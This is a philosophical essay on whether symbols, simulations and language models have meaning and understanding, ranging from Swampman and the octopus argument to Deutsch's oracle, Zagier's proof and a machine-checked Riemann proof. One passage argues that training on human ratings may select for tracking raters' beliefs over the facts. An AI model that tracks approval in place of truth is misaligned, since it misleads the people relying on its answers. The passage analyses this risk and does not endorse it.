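One possible source of a symbol's meaning is its history. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He thought the track doesn't depict Churchill, since the ant has never seen him or a picture of him. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the similar example of a photograph of an identical twin, which shows only that twin although it looks just like both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, Putnam concluded from cases like the ant's that a word refers to a thing only if the two have an appropriate causal connection.

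By this rule, two café tables with identical entries could differ in meaning. If technicians measured a real room for the starting values, a causal path leads from the wooden queen to certain numbers, and those numbers can be about that queen. If someone typed in random values that happened to match, the numbers would not be about the queen, and the table would be like the ant's track.

Putnam applied the rule to a brain that has always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. When this brain thinks "tree", it isn't thinking about trees, because it has never had contact with one. *Brains in a Vat* objects that his account, combined with some of his other assumptions, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think. A person would apparently have to investigate the outside world to learn what their own words were about. Donald Davidson agreed with Putnam that outside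 facts help to determine the contents of thoughts, but argued that people know what they think without having to investigate those facts.

In a 1987 thought experiment, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys him as he stands nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by "house", because it never learned the word. He added that an artificial being could think, and that Swampman only needs time to build up a history with the things it talks about.

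If programmers copied a simulated chess player's brain from a real player's, his words would have a stronger claim to meaning than those of Swampman, who duplicates a person only by chance. The simulated player's word "queen" might inherit its meaning from the real player's, as the words in a photocopied letter inherit theirs from the original. If the simulation also included his childhood, he would have learned the word from simulated boards, and it would seem to refer to simulated queens instead. Both conclusions assume that he has thoughts, which Searle would deny.

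Davidson's verdict seems wrong to many philosophers. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them "Swampman intuitionists" because they feel that anything with the exact structure of a normal human would have thoughts about things, however it arose. Their position is hard to dismiss. If Swampman leaves the swamp and takes the right road to Davidson's house, the natural explanation is that it believes the house is there. Davidson has to say that this explanation is false on the first day and becomes true later, even though Swampman finds its way by the same means throughout.

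### What natural selection favoured

In 1984 the American philosopher Ruth Millikan gave history a more specific role, arguing that the function of a part is what natural selection favoured it for doing. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but the pumping is what helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so it explains why there are still hearts.

Functions of this kind allow for mistakes. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that if the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. If it means what it has the function of detecting, which is flies, it is wrong when a bee causes it.

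The same idea might settle what a circuit computes. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) imagine a kind of plankton with two light sensors. It drifts if both sensors are dark, swims upwards if both receive bright light, and otherwise moves sideways. If we count dim light as no light and sideways movement as no response, the plankton computes AND, because it responds only when both sensors receive bright light. If we count dim light as light and sideways movement as a response, it computes OR. They propose that the right description depends on how the behaviour benefited the plankton's ancestors. If swimming upwards brought them to food, the system computes AND, and if any movement took them away from competitors, it computes OR. They accept that if some of the plankton moved to waters where the rest of the body no longer relied on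 the system's output, the system would stop computing in those plankton, even with the same structure.

Selection narrows down what a state means but often leaves several possible meanings, because the same history of selection fits more than one description. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that a state in a toad's brain represents small, dark, moving objects, because toads with such states caught more flies. But the small, dark things that moved past those toads were mostly flies, and flies were food, so the same history also fits "fly" and "food". If a toad snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it, it has made a mistake if the state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving object".

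### What a simulated heart is for

On Millikan's account, a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that explains why this one exists. Real hearts exist because their predecessors pumped blood, so a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, which is why we say something is wrong with it. The fact that a simulated heart moves no blood therefore doesn't by itself show that it lacks this function. But a hospital keeps a simulated heart because it predicts how real hearts behave, so its function is to represent pumping, and it fails when its predictions are wrong. A simulation that accurately shows a diseased heart's weak beat is working properly.

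The answer could change if the simulation included evolution. Suppose simulated animals with better hearts leave more simulated offspring for millions of generations. The hearts in the last generation are there because earlier ones moved simulated blood, so by Millikan's standard they have a function of their own, which is to move simulated blood. A second run that started from the last generation and matched the first from then on would lack this history, and perhaps the function too.

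Many people will doubt this for the same reason that they doubt Davidson's verdict on Swampman. A surgeon who examined Swampman's heart would say that it works well, and would call it failing if a valve began to leak. In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins instead defined a part's function as what it contributes to some ability of the larger system. By this definition, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping, and a simulated heart has the corresponding function in a simulated body, whatever its history. However, a heart's noise helps doctors diagnose disease, and Cummins's definition gives no clear reason to deny that this is one of the heart's functions. His account seems closer to what surgeons need for a heart in a working body, while Millikan's account better explains why hearts exist.

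### The coin machine

People can also give a thing its purpose, as the bank and the hotel did with their gates. In 1987 Dennett described a drinks machine that an American company builds to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state, Q, and it releases a drink. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight also produces Q, but this is an error. Panama's quarter-balboa coin produces Q too, and in the United States that is also an error. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to sell drinks there, Q comes to mean a quarter-balboa, even though nothing inside the machine has changed, and it is now an error when a US quarter produces Q.

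A perfect simulation of the machine would include a simulated Q. If the owner uses the simulation to plan for Panama, the simulated Q stands for the real machine's state there, and so indirectly for quarter-balboas. It gets this meaning from the owner's plans, as a map gets its meaning from the people who use it. If meaning depends only on intentions, a simulation that nobody had made or used for a purpose would have no meaning.

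The owner's intention to collect quarter-balboas is also about something, so its meaning needs a source as much as Q's does. If that source is another intention, then that intention needs a source too, and the explanation never ends. Searle ends it at the brain, which he thinks produces meaning by its own causal powers. Dennett ends it at natural selection, which gave brains their functions without intending anything, and he thinks the meaning of our own states is no more fundamental than Q's. He therefore has to accept that some questions about meaning have no exact answer. For instance, there may be no fact about what Q means while the machine is on the ship to Panama. This is harder to accept about a person's thoughts than about a drinks machine.

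### Use

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is usually its use. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings one. The sound is a word for slabs because of its part in this practice, where the assistant can also make mistakes, such as bringing a beam. Similarly, the café's salt shaker is a queen because of how the chess players use it.

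Use explains the gate example well, because what each gate is wired to makes one part of a lock and the other part of an alarm. In a similar example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, a circuit moves a robot's arm in one setting when either of two sensors is stimulated, and in another setting only when both are. Shagrir thinks that different interpretations of the circuit explain the difference. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* objects that the circuit receives different voltages in the two settings, so its inputs explain the arm's movements without any interpretation. On either account, the circuit has to be considered together with what it is connected to.

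Other philosophers have focused on inference, the use of words in reasoning. Part of knowing what "checkmate" means is knowing that it ends the game and that the king has no legal way out. Piantadosi and Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022, as Millière and Buckner describe. Some terms, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", have a clear meaning but nothing obvious to point to, and their meaning seems to come from their relations to other words. People's writing contains a great deal of evidence about those relations, so a model could learn them without seeing anything.

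If words get their meaning from use, the words in a perfect simulation of the café would have their own meaning and wouldn't need to inherit it. The simulated players draw the same conclusions from "the queen is guarded" as the real players do, and they correct each other's illegal moves. Since they use "queen" for simulated pieces, the word would mean those pieces.

However, relations among symbols may not determine what the symbols are about. The gate's pattern of high and low is the same in the bank and the hotel, and it fits both keys and smoke. Goldstein and Levinstein note that different sets of things in the world can share one structure, so a matching structure doesn't determine which of them a state refers to. Millière and Buckner add that if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, a change to any belief could change every meaning. The philosopher Ned Block, who helped develop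 the inferential view, included connections from the senses and to action. Including them makes it much easier to say what a word is about, but it also means that inference alone isn't enough.

### Contact with the world

In a 1990 paper, Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is the difficulty of giving symbols a meaning of their own. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary could look up a string of characters but would find only more characters. Harnad wanted the interpretation of symbols to be intrinsic to the system and not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He proposed starting with a few symbols that a system can match to things through its senses. A system that could pick out horses and stripes could then learn that a zebra is a "striped horse" and recognise the first one it saw.

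A closed simulation of the café has no senses. On Harnad's view, its numbers are about queens only because someone interprets them that way, even if the simulation reproduces every atom perfectly. The simulated players have simulated eyes that respond to simulated queens. Whether that grounds their words depends on whether a simulated eye can see, and Harnad's comparison with the furnace that heats only a simulated house suggests he would say it can't. If a camera continually updated the program to match the real café, some of the program's states would meet his requirement for grounding.

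But people think about many things they have never met, such as dinosaurs, so the contact that meaning requires can't be too direct. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a barometer, whose reading indicates a coming storm. A drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, but neither causes the other. If such an indirect connection is enough, written reports might also connect a system to the things they describe. Harnad would reply that a reader of reports already knows what some of the words mean, so the argument depends on whether a system can start learning meanings from text alone.

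### The octopus

The best-known argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who published it in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable on the sea floor. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to take one islander's place without the other noticing. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult and asks for advice on building it, or asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus couldn't give useful help, because it doesn't know what the words are about. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and conclude that a system trained only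 on the form of language, such as a text-only language model, cannot learn it.

As a prediction about behaviour, this has not held up. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got nonsense, but current chatbots give sensible advice. They have an advantage over the octopus because they trained on trillions of words rather than two people's messages. Bender and Koller could still say that the advice has meaning only for the person who reads it, as Searle says of the Chinese room's answers.

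Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent, but they reject the claim that it could never represent a catapult. Scientists infer microscopic things from patterns they can observe, and a sufficiently clever octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment as evidence that networks can do something similar. Models trained on the output of a hidden process developed internal states that tracked the process. The process was a simple mathematical system, so the experiment shows that such inference is possible but leaves open how well it works in more complex cases. They also point out that the octopus argument doesn't apply directly to the many current models that take images as well as text.

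### Borrowed words

Another reply is that a model's words refer to things because people's words do. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen based this reply on the work of the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke argued that someone first gives a name to a person or thing, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still use the name "Feynman" to talk about him. If a language model belongs to the community that passes names on, its words could refer in the same way, even if it has little information about the things they refer to.

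The model's output is then quite unlike the ant's track. A model prints "Churchill" because people who knew Churchill wrote about him, others read them and wrote more, and developers trained the model on the result. The model's use of names therefore inherits meaning from those writers.

Kripke also required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Gary Ostertag raised this as a problem for the reply in 2025, because it is unclear whether language models can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several answers from the same year:

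- Steffen Koch argues that a model's design does the work of the intention, because developers build it to continue the patterns of use in its training data.
- Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether, and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a name.
- Emma Borg argues that a model's sentences have their ordinary meaning because the model defers to the linguistic community, though she denies that it has the kind of meaning of its own that agency or conscious understanding requires.

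These answers seem enough for familiar names, but models also coin new ones. A model may draw a figure out of keyboard characters and name its parts, and it can't have got those names from earlier speakers. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compared language models to a library in 2024, call this the novel reference problem. They suggest that a model has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to name something, if treating it as having them is the best way to explain what it does. Pepp thinks a more basic ability to have a thing in mind might be enough.

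Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that a model's words have meaning through borrowed reference. It leaves open whether any of the model's internal states are about Churchill. A photocopy of a letter about Churchill also refers to him, but nobody thinks the photocopier has learned anything about him.

### What training selects for

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue, in work last revised in 2025, that a language model's internal states can be about the world. On their account, a state must carry information about something in the world, and a process of selection must have given it the function of doing so. The training text supplies an indirect causal link, since the world shaped what people wrote. However, predicting the next word seems to select only for keeping track of language, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Coelho Mollo and Millière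 therefore rely on a later stage of training, in which developers adjust the model according to people's ratings of its answers. Because raters prefer accurate answers, this stage can favour states that help the model get facts right. If so, a text-only model can have states about the world, and adding a camera is neither necessary nor enough for this.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the first stage of training may already count as selection. They compare the weights that training produces with the traits that natural selection keeps. Unlike mutations, the adjustments in training aren't random, but they think this doesn't matter because both processes provide a standard for success and failure.

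The toad's problem also applies to language models. Raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so a model could do just as well by tracking what raters believe as by tracking the facts. Likewise, a state that helps a model predict sentences about Paris might be about the city or only about what people write about it. The training history fits both descriptions as long as people are right, but tracking the facts would lower the model's score when people are wrong. This suggests that the selected function is often closer to tracking opinion. Training on tasks with a mechanical check better supports Mollo and Millière's view. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, so a state that helps a model write working code is more plausibly about what the code does.

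A copy of a trained model would inherit any functions that the original's states have, because the copy exists because of what training selected. But suppose someone filled a file with random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. If internal states get their meaning from selection, nothing inside this model would be about anything, just as Swampman's word "house" is about nothing for Davidson. The model would still answer every question as the trained model does, and someone examining its circuits would find no difference.

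## The difference between predicting and understanding

The model made of random numbers predicts the next word exactly as well as the trained one, whatever its internal states are about. Instrumentalists hold that a scientific theory is only a tool for making predictions, and that any explanation it offers is decoration. Deutsch's chapter *The Theory of Everything* quotes a passage in which the physicist Steven Weinberg takes this view. Weinberg wrote that the important thing is to predict, for example, the images on astronomers' photographic plates, and that it "simply doesn't matter" whether we ascribe them to gravitational fields or to curved space and time.

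Deutsch answers the instrumentalists with a thought experiment in which an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an oracle, a machine that predicts the result of any possible experiment but explains nothing. If the instrumentalists were right, we would then have no further use for theories except as entertainment.

### Building a spaceship with an oracle

Suppose engineers want to build an interstellar spaceship. They can describe a design and a test flight to the oracle, and it will predict how the flight goes. But Deutsch says it couldn't design the ship, and if it predicted an explosion on takeoff, it couldn't tell them how to prevent one. He thinks they couldn't even begin to improve the design without understanding how the ship worked. The oracle would replace experiments, saving the cost of laboratories and the lives of test pilots, but it wouldn't replace theories. Deutsch adds that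 the physical world is already an oracle of this kind, since it gives us the result of any experiment we manage to carry out, without an explanation.

Deutsch is right that the oracle alone supplies no design, but he goes too far in saying that nobody could improve one without understanding it. Suppose a rocket design consists of 100 choices, such as the thickness of a valve, with ten options for each. That makes 10¹⁰⁰ designs, far too many to try one by one. But the oracle predicts how high each ship gets before it explodes, so an engineer who understood nothing about rockets could vary one choice at a time and keep whichever option gets the ship highest. Trying the nine alternatives for each choice takes 900 questions, which would be enough to find the best design if each choice affected the height independently of the others. In a real rocket the choices interact, because a bigger tank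 needs a stronger engine, so the search would take many more rounds and might stop at a poor design that no single change improves. Still, natural selection produced wings in roughly this way, without any understanding and with the physical world in place of the oracle.

After a successful search, the engineer would have a working blueprint and a log of thousands of predicted flights. From the log, the engineer could learn what happens after many different changes, for instance that the ship explodes at 12 kilometres with a thinner valve, but not why. If the next ship had to take off from a planet with twice the gravity, the engineer would have to search again, while someone who knew what the valve does could say which parts to strengthen. Somebody also had to draw up the list of 100 choices. If the fault lay in a part that wasn't on the list, asking more questions wouldn't correct it.

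Since the oracle can predict "any possible experiment", a quicker way to get a design is to ask what a thousand engineers would produce if they were shut in a well-equipped laboratory for fifty years. The oracle would predict both their blueprint and their report on why it works. Deutsch says that many experiments would be too complex to describe to the oracle, and in practice this one surely would be. In principle, though, an oracle that predicts the result of every experiment must sometimes give explanations, because some experiments produce them. The person who asked would still have to read the report to understand the ship.

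Deutsch's case for explanation is stronger when it concerns which questions to ask. He points out that nobody has tested whether eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Scientists reject the idea untested because it comes with no account of how the cure would work, and there are infinitely many ideas like it. An oracle could give the result of each test without anyone running it, but there would still be infinitely many ideas to ask it about. Deutsch allows that for weather forecasting a perfect oracle might satisfy us almost as well as a theory. But real forecasts are imperfect, so he wants to know whether tomorrow's wind will come from a nearby area of high pressure or from a distant hurricane, because he would take more precautions if it were the hurricane.

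### Explanations, what-if questions and compression

Whether the searching engineer understands the ship at all depends on what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, compare the main accounts by asking of each when a system S understands a target T. They illustrate the differences with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measured distances and gets 83 per cent of the questions on a test right. EQUATION calculates

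d = ½gt²,

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. It ignores air resistance and gets only 76 per cent right. But for a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP gives nothing unless somebody happened to measure that case.

A scientist who thinks understanding means doing well on the test will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. One who treats the score only as evidence of understanding may prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues call accounts model-based if they define understanding by a system's internal workings and ability-based if they define it by what the system can do. Either kind can add a requirement about the system's history or experience. Chen and colleagues don't choose among these accounts, but they argue that people who haven't said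 which one they are using will misunderstand each other.

Many philosophers take understanding to be the grasp of an explanation, which usually makes it model-based. Deutsch, who holds a strict version of this view, says that a formula for the planets' positions covers infinitely more facts than the astronomers' archives but expresses no more understanding, because it doesn't explain them. By that standard, even EQUATION falls short without an account of what gravity is. It is hard to say what grasping an explanation adds to storing it. Chen and colleagues mention a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it, and we would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

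James Woodward, whose theory of causes came up in the discussion of the Thirty Years War, ties understanding to the ability to answer what-if questions, such as how far the object would fall in three seconds on the Moon. A user who can change EQUATION's value of g to the Moon's 1.6 gets 7.2 metres, whereas LOOK-UP would need new measurements. This account is easy to test and allows for degrees of understanding, since one person may be able to answer more such questions than another.

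A third idea is that we understand facts when we fit them into a simple whole. Chen and colleagues trace one version to the philosopher Philip Kitcher. On this view Newton's laws give a deeper model than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's follow from Newton's. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses a measure of simplicity from information theory. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data one by one, L(H) the number needed to state a rule, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in whatever the rule leaves out. The rule compresses the data if

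L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

As a hypothetical example, a list of 1,000 distances at 20 bits each takes 20,000 bits. If EQUATION's formula takes 500 bits to state and correcting for air resistance takes three bits per distance, the formula and corrections together take 3,500 bits.

Freeborn builds this into a definition meant to cover both machines and people. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target that tracks the property without memorising it, if stable conventions connect the model's terms to the target, and if the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. Understanding increases as the model compresses more and as its predictions hold under a wider range of changes. For example, the astronomer Tycho Brahe had accurate tables of past planetary positions and could predict a little by filling in the gaps. Kepler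 could derive the positions from ellipses. Newton showed that the ellipses follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and Carl Friedrich Gauss connected that square to how a field spreads from a point in three-dimensional space.

Deutsch and Freeborn disagree about whether Kepler's laws, which describe the orbits but not their cause, provide understanding. Freeborn's view that they do seems better. An astronomer who knows that orbits are ellipses can spot a faulty observation or work out a new planet's path from a few sightings, and neither is possible with only a list of observations. Deutsch is right that Kepler's laws left something unexplained, but so did Newton's theory, since Newton could not say why gravity follows an inverse-square law.

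### What a perfect simulator satisfies

The stored table from the café is a LOOK-UP for a single game, and it fails all three accounts. A running simulator that can start from any arrangement of atoms does much better. It can compute where atoms would go in every hypothetical case, which no physicist can do. It also compresses, because it generates an endless series of states from a few short laws and one starting state, though that state is enormous. For the positions of atoms, the simulator meets all of Freeborn's conditions.

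The simulator fails the condition about conventions in the case of checkmate. Freeborn counts such conventions as part of a system only if they are fixed in advance and run automatically, and nothing in the simulator matches arrangements of atoms to kings and rooks. If a chess player has to read the output, at most the player and the simulator together understand the game. Chen and colleagues call such a combination a distributed system, and the engineer with the oracle is another example of one.

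Programmers could add a routine that recognises the pieces and announces the winner. The simulator could then answer "What if a bishop had been able to take the queen?" and would satisfy Woodward's account for many questions about chess. It would still not grasp the explanation, because it would predict that Black's rook takes the queen and that the knight then gives mate but have no state representing the plan that connects the two moves. The simulated White might have such a plan, but the rest of the program would not use it to answer questions.

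### Checking a proof and seeing its point

A similar gap exists in mathematics. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof just means checking that each step is correct. He thought it did for some people, but that most also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another" (quoted in Gupta and Pruthi), and that the steps seem arbitrary to them until they know this.

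A proof that Don Zagier published in 1990 shows what Poincaré meant. It establishes that every prime number which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Take 13, and list every triple of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which

x² + 4yz = 13.

The equation x² + 4yz = 13 has three solutions in positive integers: (1,1,3), (1,3,1) and (3,1,1). Swapping y and z exchanges the first two and leaves (3,1,1) unchanged. Any solution that the swap leaves unchanged has y = z, so the equation becomes x² + (2y)² = 13. For (3,1,1), this gives 9 + 4 = 13.

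For a large prime p, nobody needs to write out the triples. The swap sorts them into pairs, so if their number is odd, at least one must be left over, and that one gives the two squares. To show that the number is odd, Zagier pairs the triples in another way. He replaces (x, y, z) by

- (x + 2z, z, y − x − z) if x is less than y − z;
- (2y − x, y, x − y + z) if x lies between y − z and 2y;
- (x − 2y, x − y + z, y) if x is greater than 2y.

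Applying this rule twice brings back the original triple. For 13, the rule exchanges (1,3,1) with (3,1,1) and leaves (1,1,3) alone. In general, a triple stays the same only in the middle case when x = y. The equation then becomes x(x + 4z) = p. Since p is prime, x must be 1 and z must be (p − 1)/4, so exactly one triple stays the same and the number of triples is odd.

A reader can check all of this with school algebra and still may not understand it. Gupta and Pruthi, who argue that a world model falls short of understanding, list the abilities this reader may lack, drawing on Jeremy Avigad. Someone who understands a proof can pick out its key steps, explain why they were natural to try, and outline the strategy.

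What-if questions supply part of this. Suppose the reader tries 21, which also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 but isn't prime. The triples are (1,1,5), (1,5,1), (3,1,3) and (3,3,1). Zagier's rule leaves two of them unchanged, (1,1,5) and (3,3,1), because 21 is both 1 × 21 and 3 × 7. The total is even, the swap pairs each triple with a different one, and 21 is not the sum of two squares. The reader now knows where the proof depends on p being prime, but the three-part rule still seems arbitrary.

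A picture makes the rule look less arbitrary. Each triple (x,y,z) can be drawn as a square of side x with a y-by-z rectangle against each side, like the sails of a windmill, with total area x² + 4yz. The triple (3,1,1) gives a 3-by-3 square with a small square sticking out near each corner. The same outline also divides into a small square in the middle and four 3-by-1 strips around it, which is (1,3,1). Zagier's rule pairs triples that have the same outline. The outline for (1,1,3) is a cross with long arms, which divides in only one way.

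The picture makes the proof longer without making the theorem any more certain. Zagier's original proof is a single sentence, yet Gupta and Pruthi cite an online discussion among mathematicians who could easily check it but struggled to understand it. This is a problem for the view that understanding is compression. A short proof helps understanding only if the reader can use its ideas elsewhere.

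### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that there is also an unreleased version in ordinary language, about 60,000 pages long.

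The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day and set out the evidence. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code passed.

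Mathematicians treat understanding the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a separate task. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three new results by how "digested" they are, with a proof about fluids that people can read at the top and the Riemann proof at the bottom. Tao expects the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, though it helps that mathematicians can question Alpöge. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years.

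Like Deutsch's oracle, Lean's checker gives a result without an explanation. It checks whether the steps of a proof are valid, but doesn't show which of them matter or why anyone would try them. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one". A mathematician who had to find a proof by hand nearly always understood it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, concludes that proofs served as a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding, and proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations" as they have for new proofs.

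De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and want to keep the word "proof" for arguments that people can grasp and share. Such a proof gives readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. De Toffoli and Duede admit that the proofs people write often have gaps and small mistakes, and that in practice mathematicians trust one another about fields outside their own. They are right that the Lean code alone gives readers little insight, but "empty" is too strong, because many earlier theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why.

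How much is missing also depends on why people wanted the answer. In a September post, Tao (2026) says that settling whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down would hardly change weather forecasting. He worries that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. For such a problem, most of the value lies in what mathematicians learn by solving it. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao also argued for giving less credit to the first proof of a result and more to finding its "right proof". According to Landymore, Alpöge suspects that most of the Riemann proof is unnecessary, so a much shorter version may be possible. But Zagier's one-sentence proof shows that shortening a proof doesn't by itself make anyone understand it.

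### The problem that Bohr's atom solved

Gupta and Pruthi's last example comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that to understand a theory one must know what problem it was meant to solve. In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, each with a fixed energy. When an electron jumps to a lower orbit, the atom gives off the difference as light. In hydrogen, the energy of orbit number n is −13.6/n² electronvolts, so a jump from the third orbit to the second releases

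13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.89 electronvolts.

This is red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, and glowing hydrogen does give off a sharp line of that colour.

Older physics predicted a continuous spread of colours, and Bohr introduced the strange restriction on orbits to explain why there are separate lines. Popper argues that someone who can picture the orbits and the jumps but has never heard of the lines doesn't understand the theory as a solution to anything. A program that simulated Bohr's electrons would also lack this understanding, even if it predicted every jump. Poincaré's reader similarly can't see what problem each step of a proof solves.

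Popper's requirement is convincing for understanding Bohr's theory, but less so for understanding hydrogen. A chemist can understand why hydrogen glows red without knowing what puzzled physicists in 1913. Even understanding the theory may not require the history. A student who calculated the 656-nanometre line, saw it in a lamp and noticed that a continuous range of orbits would blur it could work out the problem the theory addressed without learning who first faced it.

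Physicists no longer believe in Bohr's orbits, which is another reason to separate understanding his theory from understanding hydrogen. Chen and colleagues describe a dispute over whether understanding must rest on truths. One side points out that false idealisations, such as a frictionless surface, often help people understand real things. The other replies that the falsehood isn't what helps. Bohr's theory fits the second view fairly well, because it explains the red line using energy levels, which later physics kept. A student can understand the whole theory and still understand hydrogen only in part.

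### People who predicted an AI but misdescribed it

Ordinary people's ability to predict can also differ from their ability to explain. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each graph contained either a peak or a valley that decided its class, hidden among random bumps of about the same size. Coloured shading marked the part of the graph that the AI's decision depended on, but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

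Of the 51 people whose shading was always in the right place, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. Someone guessing would do that well about 0.6 per cent of the time, so luck explains hardly any of these scores. Yet only 12 of the 23 described the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong rule, such as the overall trend of the graph, and two reported no pattern. Most of those in the group who described the rule correctly also predicted well (12 of 14).

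Baer and colleagues are cautious about this result, which comes from an exploratory analysis of small numbers. An unfamiliar shape is hard to describe in a few words, and the researchers may have misjudged some short answers. The nine people may have had the right rule without being able to state it. Freeborn calls this tacit understanding, and gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball without solving equations. The nine may instead have learned something that usually agrees with the rule. A what-if test could separate the two explanations. The researchers could draw a graph that rises overall but has a valley in the shaded part, and see which feature people follow.

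Participants' own sense that they understood the AI would not have been enough to show that they did. In another group, the shading covered only 55 per cent of the right region, and people predicted 52.5 per cent of the decisions, hardly better than chance, yet 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

### Whether prediction over a wide enough range is all there is

An instrumentalist can accept all these cases and reply that the predictions covered too few situations. The engineer who searched with the oracle can't predict what a ship needs on a planet with twice the gravity. Someone who has only checked Zagier's proof for 13 can't say what will happen with 21, and the people who described the wrong rule might make mistakes on altered graphs. Once a person gets all such cases right, the instrumentalist says, understanding adds nothing more. Part of this fits the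 other accounts, since answering a what-if question is making a prediction, and Freeborn uses the range of successful prediction as one of two measures of how much a system understands.

The philosopher Ned Block, whom Chen and colleagues cite, objected by imagining a machine that holds a conversation entirely from look-up tables. It would respond as well as a person over any range its tables covered, but few people would say that it understood anything. The instrumentalist can answer that no such machine could exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything of ordinary size that covers so wide a range must exploit regularities. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim. Wide prediction is now strong evidence that a system has a compact model, and the model distinguishes the system from Block's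 tables.

The reply also leaves out abilities that aren't predictions. Someone who understands the spaceship thinks of testing the valve, and someone who understands Zagier's proof can say which step to look at first. A defender can try to recast these as predictions about which test will be informative or which step will matter. That works if somebody supplies a list of candidates, but the engineer with the oracle also needed such a list, and drawing it up was part of the problem. Unlike the view that understanding is only prediction, an ability-based account can count these abilities alongside prediction.

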